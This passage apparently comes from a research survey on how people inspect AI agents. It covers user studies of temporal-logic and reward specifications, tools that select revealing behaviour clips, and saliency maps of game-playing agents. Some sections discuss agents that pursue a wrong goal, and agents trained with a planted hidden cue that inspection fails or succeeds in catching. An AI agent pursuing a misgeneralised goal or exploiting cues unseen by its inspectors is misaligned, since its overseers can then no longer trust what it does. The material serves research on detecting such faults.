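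One participant described a better strategy than looking for wins. They imagined that their robot was "suicidal" and trying to get tagged, and if it couldn't get tagged, they checked whether it could run out of time. This replaces a vague question about everything the robot might do with a search for a single bad run. Hurley and colleagues recommend testing people who look for such cases professionally, such as lawyers and forensic accountants. They also suggest using software to find runs that barely satisfy the specification, which is possible because STL can measure how narrowly a run complies.

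### Goals and rewards in small tasks

Rani and colleagues got much better results with people who had no expertise in AI. In their tasks, a robot moved a suitcase, a robot stacked blocks on a table, or a battery-powered car collected a passenger. Each task had four or five actions and six or seven facts that could be true or false, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase". A goal was a list of facts to make true. A reward function was a table of points for taking an action while a fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

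Fifteen people read specifications and picked the matching behaviour from three videos. They chose correctly in 93% of cases for goals and 91% for rewards. With three tasks per person, that is 42 and 41 correct answers out of 45, a difference of one answer. Most participants still said that goals were more intuitive and made behaviour easier to predict. In the STL experiment, people likewise preferred the English text, but it did not measurably improve their answers.

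A different group of 15 watched a behaviour and wrote a specification for it. In the main study, 82% of the goals and 53% of the reward functions were wrong. The usual mistake with goals was to include conditions that were true only partway through the behaviour. Someone who saw the robot pick up a suitcase, carry it and put it down would include "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot was no longer holding it at the end. The resulting goal described an end state that the robot could not reach.

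Rani and colleagues then tried two variations. When they added animations that showed facts becoming false, five new participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right. In a version of the suitcase task where people gave points for facts alone, another 15 got 67% right in both formats. So the poor result for goals owed a lot to how the videos presented the facts. Even so, about a third of the specifications remained wrong in tasks with very few parts. (Experts also make errors when they write rewards.)

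The experiment doesn't show that people can find their own mistakes by rereading the specifications they write. The readers and writers were different people, and the readers saw only correct specifications. No one had to notice that a specification was faulty, or to predict what their own faulty specification would produce.

### Why the accuracies are not comparable

| Study | What participants decided | Answers offered | Score from random guessing | Mean accuracy |
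|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | Does every permitted plan win, and if not, why? | 3 | 33% | 45% |
| Hurley and colleagues | Does every permitted plan win? | 2 | 50% | 62–67% |
| Rani and colleagues | Which video matches the specification? | 3 | 33% | 91–93% |

Part of the gap between 45% and 65% comes from the number of answers. Suppose a participant knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses evenly among $m$ options on the rest. Their accuracy is then $k + (1-k)/m$, and solving for $k$ gives

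$$k = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

By this formula, participants knew about 18% of the answers in the first STL experiment, 30% in the second and 88% in the video task. These figures are rough. The formula assumes unbiased guessing, but participants in the first STL experiment favoured "valid". Always answering "valid" would have scored 50%, and with that as the baseline, the formula no longer shows that they knew any of the answers. Some of them may also have known that a specification was invalid but picked the wrong reason, an error that isn't possible in a two-way choice.

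The remaining gap to the video task is large, probably mainly because participants were asked different questions. Picking a video is a version of the prediction problem, and a participant can eliminate two videos without thinking about what else the specification permits. In the STL experiments, participants had to come up with a dangerous run on their own or satisfy themselves that none existed.

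The video task was also smaller and used a table of points or a list of facts instead of nested formulas. No experiment here varied one of these features while keeping the others fixed, so we can't say how much each contributes. A useful experiment would show people the same specification twice, once asking them to choose among three videos and once asking whether the specification allows anything bad. Siu and colleagues make a similar proposal. They suggest asking inspectors which of several specifications is valid, so that they can't simply agree, and showing example runs alongside the specification.

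### Explaining a reward function to people

A common form of reward function multiplies each feature of a situation by a weight and adds the results. A delivery robot might gain 5 points for delivering a parcel, lose 1 for each minute and lose 3 for each wet floor it crosses. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) distinguishes explanations that describe the features and weights from explanations that show behaviour. A description could include all the weights, a subset of them, or an abstraction that groups related features. Explanations through behaviour could show runs of the agent, selected moments, or how much each part of the reward contributes to a choice.

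In later experiments, reported in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), they found that stating the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity they tried. When rewards had more features, people understood them less well and had a higher workload. Showing all or nearly all of the information also raised the workload. Among the indirect methods, abstractions supported understanding best, and in complex settings they also reduced the workload.

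Printing the reward is therefore a good approach when it fits on a page, but only if its features mean something to a person. A reward model inside a neural network has no such list of features to print.

Knowing the weights is different from knowing the behaviour, and *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) uses a separate score for each. For the first score, a person ranks the features by importance. The number of pairwise rankings they share with the true reward is then divided by the number of distinct pairwise rankings in either list. If the true order is A, B, C and someone answers A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on the order of B and C. The two lists therefore contain four distinct pairwise rankings, two of them shared, and the score is 0.5.

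In the second, the person draws the route they think is best. If $R(\xi^*)$ is the return of the best route, $R(\xi^-)$ that of the worst and $R(\xi^H)$ that of the person's route, the score is

$$1 - \frac{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^H)}{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^-)}$$

Where the best possible route earns 6 points and the worst −4, a route that earns 4 scores 0.8.

In one experiment, 51 people saw simplified maps of a five-by-five grid in which each square had a reward between −1 and 1. The maps merged squares into at most eight coloured regions. Some merged squares with similar rewards, while others merged them by position, such as into vertical strips. Distortion measures how badly a map misstates the rewards. It is the average squared error when each square's reward is predicted as well as possible from its region. If two squares are worth 1 and two are worth −1, pairing squares of equal value gives a distortion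 of 0, while pairing each 1 with a −1 gives a distortion of 1, because the best prediction for every square is then 0.

People understood the reward less well when distortion was higher. On a grid with random rewards, the correlation was −0.83 for rankings and −0.68 for routes. On a grid where rewards fell off smoothly from one square, it was −0.97 for rankings and −0.63 for routes. More detailed maps were associated with a higher workload on the random grid, but on the smooth grid the correlation was weak and not significant.

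The result for rankings is close to what one would expect if people correctly read a distorted explanation. Choosing routes also requires planning, which adds errors and may explain why distortion is more weakly linked to route choice. In a further experiment that attached rewards to colours, distortion still predicted how well people ranked features, but not how well they chose routes. Sanneman and colleagues suspect that the more complicated pictures caused this. Whatever the cause, people can learn fairly well from an explanation what an agent values and still predict its behaviour poorly.

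Sanneman's (2023) thesis on the wider programme, *Transparent Value Alignment*, reports statistical evidence for this split. A factor analysis of four measures found two components, one for agreement about features and weights and one for agreement about behaviour. So a quiz on what a reward function contains would be a weak test of whether someone can inspect an agent trained on it. Participants in the explanation experiments are also told what the reward is and asked to use it. They do not judge whether anyone should want that reward, which is the question in validation.

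People can still learn more about an agent from the components of its reward than from watching it. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) compared video summaries with displays of how each component influenced the agent's choices. The displays helped people judge the agent's preferences in both test environments, and adding videos did not improve their judgements overall. Here too, people's satisfaction ratings did not rise with their accuracy.

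### Specifications in plain language

People prefer words to formulas, so some tools let them state what they want in ordinary English and have a language model write the logic. *ReasonSTL* (2026) presents such a translator for STL and describes earlier systems that turn English into LTL, including one in which users give feedback to refine or disambiguate the formula. These tools make specifications easier to write, but the person must then judge whether the generated formula matches their English sentence.

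Tests of translators usually leave out that judgement. *Seeing, Saying, Solving* (2025), on robots that ask one another for help, tests its translator on 7,500 pairs of English instructions and LTL formulas, and counts an answer as accurate if it is logically equivalent to the paired formula. This is a sound test of translation, and a program can run it without a human reader. But it can't show whether the person who gave an instruction would have spotted a wrong formula, or whether the paired formula captured what they meant.

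Translating the formula back into English for approval would not necessarily solve the problem. "Eventually at the flag and eventually at home" is plain English and still has the fault. The text format in the STL experiment similarly replaced symbols with words, and it did not significantly improve accuracy. A freer paraphrase might do better if it stated the consequence, for example "the robot does not have to come back", but the person or program writing it would first have to find the loophole.

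People without training can handle simple temporal logic when they use it to ask questions. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, a tool in which a user builds a short query about an agent's behaviour and receives video clips that match it. Participants with no training in logic could pick the English description that matched a query, and the query that matched a description, from four options, though some struggled with constraints and with relations between agents. A misread query does less harm than a misread specification, because the clips show users what they asked for and they can try again. An inspector who suspects that the robot never comes home could ask for runs that end at the flag, but would have to think of that query first.

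## Choosing which examples of behaviour to show people

Suppose an agent fails from 1 in 1,000 starting points. An inspector who watches 20 random clips has only about a 2% chance of seeing a failure. For an even chance, the inspector would have to watch 693 clips, which would take nearly six hours at half a minute each. A computer can run the agent thousands of times unattended, but the inspector has time to watch only a few of those runs. Several research groups have built tools that select which runs to show.

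### Sampling situations that produce a given behaviour

Booth developed two related tools that start from a behaviour the inspector names. Bayes-TrEx finds inputs that make a classifier behave that way. *RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to robots.

An inspector might want to know when the cleaning robot stands idle in a dirty room. They write a function $b(\tau, e)$ that turns a run $\tau$ in a situation $e$ into a number, here the minutes spent idle, and choose a target $b^*$, say 10 minutes. RoCUS then draws situations and runs with probability

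$$p(e, \tau \mid b^*) \;\propto\; p(e)\; p(\tau \mid e)\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(b(\tau, e) - b^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $p(e)$ is the probability that the agent meets situation $e$ in use, and $p(\tau \mid e)$ is the probability of run $\tau$ in that situation. The last factor is largest when the behaviour equals the target, and $\sigma$ controls how fast it shrinks as the behaviour moves away from the target in either direction.

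Suppose the robot idles for 10 minutes in one room in 1,000 and nowhere else. With $\sigma = 2$, the last factor is 1 for the bad room and about 0.0000037 for each other room, so the bad room makes up 99.6% of the sample. With $\sigma = 5$, it makes up only 0.7%. Zhou and colleagues have the user choose a share $\alpha$, then set $\sigma$ so that this share of ordinary runs falls within $\sqrt{3}\,\sigma$ of the target. The sample then roughly resembles the share $\alpha$ of runs nearest the target. To find a failure that occurs in one room in 1,000, the user needs an $\alpha$ of about 0.001. With $\alpha = 0.1$, most of the clips would show runs that merely come closer to the target than usual.

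Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so RoCUS uses a standard procedure called Metropolis–Hastings sampling:

1. Pick a room at random, run the robot in it, and compute the product in the formula.
2. Change the room slightly, for example by moving a chair, and compute the product again.
3. Move to the new room if its product is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one, and otherwise stay.
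4. Record the current room, whether or not it changed, and return to step 2.

This version assumes that every change is as likely as its reverse. Users often discard the start of the record because it still depends on where the search began. According to Zhou and colleagues, a few thousand rounds are typically enough. If the inspector wants as much of a behaviour as possible rather than a specific value, RoCUS rescales the measure to between 0 and 1 and aims for 1.

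Running the robot in many random rooms and showing the most extreme results would be simpler, but Zhou and colleagues object that the clips become less varied as the number of runs grows, because they all converge on the same worst case. The method also ignores how likely that case is. Their example is a car that swerves most violently when it meets a farm animal at 60 miles an hour. Seeing this is of little use to someone who will only drive the car in New York City. The factor $p(e)$ favours showing a milder swerve around a pedestrian.

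### What RoCUS found in three kinds of controller

In one test, Zhou and colleagues compared three controllers for moving a point-sized robot through an arena of irregular obstacles, from the lower left corner to the upper right. The first was a planner that grows a tree of random collision-free moves until the tree reaches the target. The second followed a formula that steers the robot towards the target and around obstacles. The third was a neural network trained to imitate smoothed versions of the planner's paths.

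Zhou and colleagues asked for obstacle layouts in which the robot's path stayed close to a straight line. The planner's and the formula's sampled paths passed on either side of the diagonal about equally often, but the network's mostly went left. Many restarts of the sampler gave the same result, and the network's architecture did not favour either side, so they attributed the asymmetry to chance in the training data or the training itself. The sampled layouts also had obstacles very close to the network's path. The smoothing had produced example paths that cut tightly round obstacles, and the network had learned to do the same. On a real robot with imprecise motors, passing this close could cause collisions.

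The other test used a simulated arm with seven joints, which had to reach under a divider on a table. A network trained by reinforcement learning replaced the imitator. The network and the planner usually succeeded, but the formula-based controller often failed. Zhou and colleagues sampled targets where that controller's hand ended up closest to its goal, and all of them lay on the left. The formula steered only the hand, so the rest of the arm could get stuck on the divider when the target was on the right. When they made the controller keep a wider distance from the divider, it performed much better and the sampled targets lay on both sides.

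These discoveries are useful, and one led directly to the repair of the arm controller. But the people who made them had built the tool and knew the controllers well. The case studies don't measure whether another inspector would draw the right conclusion from the same samples.

RoCUS also requires the inspector to choose a behaviour to look for in advance. An inspector who searches for jerky movements will not learn about a robot that glides smoothly to the wrong corner. The sampler works best when near misses lead it towards the target behaviour. If the robot idles in one room but behaves perfectly in every similar room, small changes to the furniture won't guide the search, which may do little better than random testing.

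### Showing moments when the choice of action matters

If the inspector has no particular behaviour in mind, a tool can look for moments when a great deal depends on what the agent does next. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, measure the importance of a state $s$ as

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return the agent expects if it takes action $a$ and then follows its policy. Driving down an empty road has low importance, because slightly different steering leads to much the same result. The last moment before a motorway exit has high importance.

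Amir and Amir made summaries of three agents that had trained on Ms. Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Their program played 50 games with each agent and kept the five most important moments, at least 50 steps apart. It turned each moment into a clip of 40 steps, since a single frame would show the viewer little.

In the first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. For example, someone who chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips would choose correctly 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The advantage was statistically significant only for the pair of intermediate difficulty, the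 agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games.

A third group of summaries showed the start of play, which is what a viewer would see by watching until they ran out of time. The odds of a correct choice were twelve times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with these summaries. The opening clips were especially misleading for the pair of agents that should have been easiest to tell apart. Amir and Amir suspect this was because the best agent took more risks early on, and some participants expected those risks to end its game.

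The most important moments in a game can all look alike, so Amir and Amir built a version that compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. In a second experiment, with 48 people, the odds of choosing correctly between the two weakest agents were 4.2 times as high with this version as with plain HIGHLIGHTS. Participants often explained that they had seen the weaker agent get caught by a ghost. Across all pairs, the odds of a correct choice were about five times as high as with random clips.

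In the second experiment, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary don't know what it leaves out.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use a similar measure but compare the best action with the average one:

$$C(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

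where $|A|$ is the number of actions. A state is critical if $C(s)$ exceeds a chosen threshold. The difference matters when one action is terrible and the others are fine. If four actions are worth 10, 9, 9 and 0, then $I = 10$ and $C = 3$. If they are worth 10, 3, 3 and 3, then $I = 7$ and $C = 5.25$. HIGHLIGHTS therefore puts the first state ahead, although almost any action would do there, while Huang and colleagues' measure favours the state with only one good option. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure can mislead when an agent has many actions and would never consider the worst.

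Huang and colleagues also define critical states using only the policy. A state is critical if the entropy of the agent's choice of action, a measure of how random the choice is, falls below a threshold. This works for agents whose training rewards them for acting randomly wherever doing so barely reduces their performance. If an agent never chose randomly between actions, every state would look critical. Huang and colleagues found the definition based on $Q$ more reliable in practice.

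The experiment on critical states had 60 participants and used two driving policies that could steer but not brake. One policy had trained for 10,000 rounds. The other had trained for 3,000 and still failed in a few simple traffic situations. Twenty participants saw ten critical states from each policy, twenty saw random states, and twenty watched each policy drive for a minute. All the participants then rated how much they trusted each policy and how likely they would be to take control from it in nine situations.

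People who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. In the other two groups, the difference was not significant. Trust ratings showed the same pattern, but most of the differences were not significant.

People who saw critical states were also less likely than people in the other groups to take control from either policy. Huang and colleagues consider this a benefit because it builds trust. An inspector might see it as a drawback, because people also trusted the policy with known faults more. The policies crashed about equally often, one every 640 steps and the other every 700, and many crashes were unavoidable, so it is hard to say how much trust either policy deserved.

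### Recognising a faulty agent

Choosing the better of two agents is easier than deciding whether a single agent has a fault, because the comparison guarantees that there is a difference to find. In these experiments, the agents differed in skill. Importance measures have a further problem with agents that have the wrong goal, because the measures rely on the agent's own estimates. Crumbs under the kitchen table don't change the expected return for the robot that seeks the corner by the window, so the moment when it drives past them gets a low score, even though the household would most like to see that moment.

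The situations an agent treats as critical may still reveal that it is faulty. Huang and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that treats stopping at an empty pedestrian crossing as critical. A passenger who sees this in the summary might decline the ride. The passenger might also notice that a summary shows nobody crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing, and be ready to take over when someone does.

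Huang and colleagues' experiment with the video game Pong comes closest to testing whether people notice such signs. They put together small sets of critical states by hand, each with at most one error. In one set, the paddle moved the wrong way as the ball arrived. Another included a harmless moment as critical, and another left out a kind of shot that the paddle needed to react to. A comparison group saw no states and was told only that the policy won 95% of its games. The 72 participants were split into six groups of about 12. They rated how much they trusted the policy, whether they would deploy it and whether it needed their help.

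The wrong movement clearly lowered the ratings on all three questions, but the harmless moment and the missing shot did not lower them significantly. People who saw these two errors tended to take control more often later, but this could easily be chance ($p = 0.11$). Almost half of those who saw a faultless set also took control in situations like those they had just watched the policy handle correctly, so taking control did not reliably show that someone had spotted a fault.

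With 12 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and Huang and colleagues suggest that people may give a policy the benefit of the doubt in a game as simple as Pong. Even so, the pattern is unsurprising, because a wrong movement is visible on the screen, while viewers notice a missing shot only if they think of it themselves and then infer from its absence that the agent doesn't treat it as important. The fault of the robot that ignores crumbs is also an omission, so it is harder to notice.

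Huang and colleagues leave open what to do about a policy that performs well in training but treats the wrong states as critical. They suspect that it will fail somewhere outside its training conditions and that people should not trust it. This suspicion is consistent with goal misgeneralisation, but their experiments didn't test it.

### Why contrasting examples help

A viewer may learn no more from a hundred similar clips than from the first one. Suppose a delivery robot loses one point per move and some unknown number of points, $m$, for crossing mud. On one map, it makes two extra moves to go around the mud. A viewer who assumes that the robot acts optimally can infer that $m \geq 2$. On another map, the detour would take four extra moves, and the robot drives through the mud, so $m \leq 4$. From the two clips together, the viewer can infer that $m$ is between 2 and 4. A viewer who had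 seen only detours, however many, might have concluded that the robot never enters mud.

The second clip is informative because the robot does something that viewers of the first clip would not expect. It is even clearer when shown beside an alternative, such as a drawing of the longer detour that the robot did not take.

Psychologists who study how people learn concepts have made similar points about teaching in general. In *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, Booth, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue that human–robot interaction researchers have not yet consulted this work. MIT AeroAstro, the university's aerospace department, reported that they used two theories from psychology to analyse 35 papers on human–robot teaching. According to one of them, the variation theory of learning, people learn a new concept through repetition, contrast,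 generalisation and variation.

For the corner-seeking robot, repetition would mean several clips in which it goes to the corner and bins the rubbish there. For contrast, a clip would show the robot still going to the corner of the same room after the rubbish had been moved to the door. Clips with other furniture and other kinds of rubbish would help viewers generalise by showing that these changes make no difference. The last clips would vary several of these features at once. The contrast exposes the fault, but clips from the training rooms offer almost nothing except repetition. According to MIT News, researchers often rely on repetition too, showing people many examples of a robot performing a single task.

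According to the other theory, analogical transfer, people approach something new by looking for something familiar that resembles it. Somebody who watches the robot tidy a corner may think of a human cleaner, who would go there because of the rubbish. The analogy predicts the robot's behaviour well until the rubbish moves. Booth and colleagues found that many of the 35 papers used parts of one theory or the other, though Booth told MIT News that this was most likely accidental. They argue for better-designed sequences of examples, but their review did not test whether such sequences work.

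### Experiments with examples chosen for teaching

Lee (2024) tested automatic versions of this idea in a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*. His program is given the reward function and works out which possible rewards each demonstration would rule out, as in the mud example. Later versions also model what the viewer probably believes. They sample rewards that fit the examples so far and work out which path a viewer who believed in each one would expect. They then choose a map on which the robot's actual path contradicts as many of those expectations as possible.

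Participants watched demonstrations in small grid games and then drew the path they thought the agent would take on six new maps per game. Lee scored some experiments by the share of participants' paths that were optimal and others by regret, which is how much less reward a participant's path earned than the best path.

| People analysed | What Lee compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | Demonstrations that rule out many, some or few rewards | 61%, 65% and 67% of paths correct, not a significant difference |
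| 108 | Simple maps that resemble the previous one, or cluttered and dissimilar maps | 45% against 31% correct on hard questions, no significant difference on easier ones |
| 212 | Selection with or without a model of the viewer's beliefs | 44% against 37% on hard questions, but 83% against 90% on easy ones |
| 204 | Tests, feedback and extra examples, or demonstrations alone | Mean regret of 0.24 against 0.42 |
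| 204 | The same teaching, or the reward's numbers alone | Mean regret of 0.24 against 0.66 |

The first result is evidence against choosing examples purely by how much an ideal reasoner would learn from them. People even rated the demonstrations that were most informative by this measure as the least informative, perhaps because they could not take in everything at once.

The benefit of showing similar maps is the most direct evidence here for teaching by contrast. When only one patch of mud changes between two maps, the viewer can tell what made the robot change its route. However, Lee compared the most similar maps with the least similar, so the gain over an ordinary selection is probably smaller. The measured benefit also came largely from one of the three games. Some viewers thought they had seen different behaviour on the same map, because the maps were so alike and they could not go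 back to check.

The largest gains came from making people predict what the agent would do. Both groups in the fourth experiment saw the same median number of items, 11 in one game and 22 in the other, but some of the teaching group's items were tests with corrections. That group had practised the task on which Lee later scored everyone, so the experiment doesn't show that better-chosen examples caused its advantage. When Lee counted paths simply as right or wrong, the difference between the groups was not significant.

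An inspector can use this method without special software by writing down what they expect the agent to do in a new room before running it there. If the prediction is wrong, the inspector learns that they have misunderstood the agent, which they might not notice from only watching a clip.

Lee's result for people given only the reward's numbers seems to contradict Sanneman and Shah, who found that stating the reward directly worked well and, as Lee reports, better than HIGHLIGHTS. Lee suggests that numbers become less useful as games become more complicated, and the gap was much larger in his harder game. But the people who received only numbers also saw no demonstrations and had no practice with feedback. They made much larger errors than those who had the full teaching, yet rated their own understanding higher, at 4.2 out of 5 compared with 3.7.

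Participants who predicted the agent's behaviour well did not always understand its goal. After the full teaching, Lee asked participants to guess the weights in the reward. In the easier game, 28 of 68 people got the sign of at least one weight wrong, mistaking something the agent avoided for something it sought, or the reverse, as did 31 of 68 in the harder game.

Lee's program also assumes that the agent is optimal for a known reward whose features people can understand. It can therefore teach people what a specification implies. If training has produced an agent that pursues something else, demonstrations computed from the specification will be clear and convincing but will misrepresent that agent. An inspector can use the program's maps to detect this only by running the trained agent on them and comparing its paths with the demonstrations.

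### The false impression of frequency

Selected clips can distort a viewer's sense of how often something happens. In the earlier example with $\sigma = 2$, more than 99 clips in 100 show an idle robot, though it idles in only one room in 1,000. A household that took the clips as typical would throw out a robot that works almost every time. Amir and Amir saw participants justify their choices by citing single events, and they conclude that a summary should show viewers the likelihood of each state it includes.

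Clips that weren't chosen for their drama can mislead too. The opening moves of Ms. Pac-Man gave viewers a worse idea of the agents than the highlights did, because the start of a game differs from the rest of it.

RoCUS partly answers the objection through the factor $p(e)$, which makes rooms where the robot idles equally long appear in the sample in proportion to how common they are. The inspector can learn that the robot idles mostly in kitchens, but not that it idles in 0.1% of all rooms. A program can estimate that rate by counting failures in ordinary runs. In 100,000 runs it would find about 100, enough to get the rate to within about 20%, and it could print "about 1 room in 1,000" beside the clip. The rate holds only for the mix of rooms in those runs.

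It is unclear whether viewers would give the number its proper weight, because none of the experiments above showed people clips and frequencies together. Amir and Amir deliberately hid the scores, and the Pong players who were told about the 95% win rate saw no clips.

Counting also requires a rule that recognises the behaviour. RoCUS requires the inspector to write this rule at the start. Someone who sees Pac-Man run into a dead end in a HIGHLIGHTS summary would have to define a dead end precisely enough for a program to detect it before they could find out how often this happens. With that definition, they could also use posterior sampling to find more cases and see whether the mazes have anything in common.

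## Looking inside game-playing agents

An inspector who cannot spot a fault by watching an agent might still find it by working out what the agent's network responds to. Several research groups tried this between 2017 and 2022 on agents that play simple video games. Games suit this because the network's input is the picture on the screen, which a program can redraw at will. The usual tool was the saliency map, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the picture that most affect the agent's output.

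### How a saliency map works

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, measured how much an agent's output changes when one spot on the screen becomes hard to see. They blurred a small patch, fed the altered picture to the network and compared the two outputs. The network gives each action $a$ a number $u_a$, called a logit, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities. If $I$ is the original picture and $I'$ the blurred one, the saliency of the patch is

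$$S = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big(u_a(I) - u_a(I')\big)^2$$

In Pong, two paddles bat a ball across the screen. Suppose an agent's logits for moving up, staying and moving down are 2, 0.5 and −1, so it moves up 79% of the time. Blurring the ball changes all three logits to 0.5, so the agent picks at random. The ball's saliency is ½(1.5² + 0² + 1.5²) = 2.25. Blurring the points display only changes the logits to 1.9, 0.5 and −0.9, so its saliency is 0.01. The saliency map would show a bright ball and a dark display. Greydanus and colleagues repeated the blur every five pixels, or 256 times for each 80-by-80 frame.

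The same arithmetic can produce misleading maps. If blurring some patch raises all three logits by 2, its saliency is 6, the highest on the screen. But the agent's behaviour does not change, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A map can also miss something important. An agent that moves right whenever it sees either a coin or a wall will keep moving right when the blur hides only one of them, so both look unimportant.

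### Agents with a hidden cue

Greydanus and colleagues tested their method on a flaw they had planted. They trained agents to imitate a strong player in three games. For some agents, a few pixels at the top of each frame indicated the strong player's most likely next action, while for the others these hint pixels were random. All the agents reached average scores at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The saliency maps made the difference clear by showing that the agents with useful hints depended on the hint pixels.

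The team then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Video only | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that relied on the hints | 15 | 8 |
| The agent that did not | 11 | 18 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

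With the maps, 21 students recognised that the first agent mainly used the hint pixels. At least three of them therefore noticed this without concluding that the other agent's strategy was more robust.

No comparison group watched the plain videos twice, so some of the improvement may come from a second look. The totals also don't show how many people changed their minds in each direction. A net gain of seven is statistically significant at the 5% level only if no more than one person switched away from the right answer.

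The cue was also unusually easy to spot, because a row of dots at the top of the screen has nothing to do with the game. By contrast, a saliency map of the corner-seeking robot in its training rooms would highlight the corner by the window. The rubbish lies there too, so the map would not show whether the robot was seeking the corner or the rubbish.

### Explanations that people draw from the maps

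Greydanus and colleagues also used the maps to explain agents without planted cues. Their Pong agent won over 95% of the time, often with a shot the built-in opponent could not return. From watching it play, they had thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But while the agent lined up the shot, the map showed little besides its own paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that exploited how predictable the game was. This is plausible, but they report no test in which the opponent behaved differently.

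In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) looked at how often researchers test explanations based on saliency maps. In 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of these were explanations of what the agent had learned. Only three came with further evidence, and in one case that evidence was more saliency maps. Some claims were hard to test, such as one that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy.

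They then tested three explanations by changing the state of the game instead of blurring pixels. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a good player opens a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball can bounce behind them. The map lit up at the tunnel, which suggests that the agent learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the map should also light up at the tunnel when it is somewhere else. But the highlight on the tunnel dimmed when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and brightened when they shifted them to the right. Also moving the ball and paddle to the other side did not restore the pattern.

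In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the maps often showed the points display as bright as the player's own figure. The agent might have been using the points to track its place on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues froze the display, made it count down, reset it at intervals or filled it with random numbers. These changes hurt the agent's performance to different degrees, usually because it died early, but the display's brightness followed nearly the same pattern over time in each case. Enemies near the player also seemed brighter on the maps than distant ones. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and brightness for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation stayed within 0.07 of zero.

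The Breakout test measured brightness, not whether the agent steered the ball towards the new tunnel, so the agent might still aim at tunnels in some positions. The researchers also picked explanations of behaviour that looked unusual, interesting or popular, so we can't infer from their results what share of the 46 claims is false. In Amidar, the saliency map did highlight a display that the agent depended on and few people would have suspected, although the map could not show how the agent used it. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore, and experiments to test the ideas people draw from them.

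### What explanations did for lay people

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested whether explanations help people without AI training understand how an agent makes decisions. Their 124 participants followed an agent in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack something in one of four quadrants, and participants predicted its choice before seeing what it did. One group saw no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, and one saw both maps and bars. The bars showed how much of each type of reward, such as damage to enemies or to friends, the agent expected from each action. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

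People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw neither ($p = 0.005$). People who saw bars, with or without saliency maps, also scored significantly higher than those who did not ($p = 0.012$). The corresponding difference for saliency maps could more easily be due to chance ($p = 0.086$).

Better descriptions did not reliably come with better predictions. Accuracy varied a lot from one decision to the next, and no group improved over time. When the agent made a counter-intuitive choice, such as attacking an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. At three decision points, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

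The bars did show that the agent predicted large penalties for harming friendly units even when it attacked enemies. Its behaviour hid this, because it seemed never to attack a friendly unit if it had another option. Anderson and colleagues traced the predictions to training, when the agent sometimes acted at random and hit friendly units. The predictions still allowed for accidents that no longer happened. Eight participants pointed this out, all of whom had seen the bars, but most who saw the bars did not.

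### Features of a CoinRun agent

The video game CoinRun is a more demanding test because two groups examined agents trained on it and only one was looking for a wrong goal. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to find out how well agents cope with new levels. A program generates levels with endlessly varied layouts, but the agent starts at the far left and the single coin is always at the far right, behind enemies and other obstacles. Collecting the coin is the only source of reward.

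Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied an agent that failed only about one level in 200. Like many agents, it had two outputs, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the expected return, which here is roughly the probability of reaching the coin. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor.

Hilton and colleagues analysed a middle layer of the network instead of the pixels. They grouped its activity into a few features, many of which responded to recognisable objects, such as coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left. They then divided the critic's estimate among the features by raising the layer's activity from zero to its actual level in small steps and adding up how much each feature changed the estimate. Coins usually made a positive contribution and enemies a negative one.

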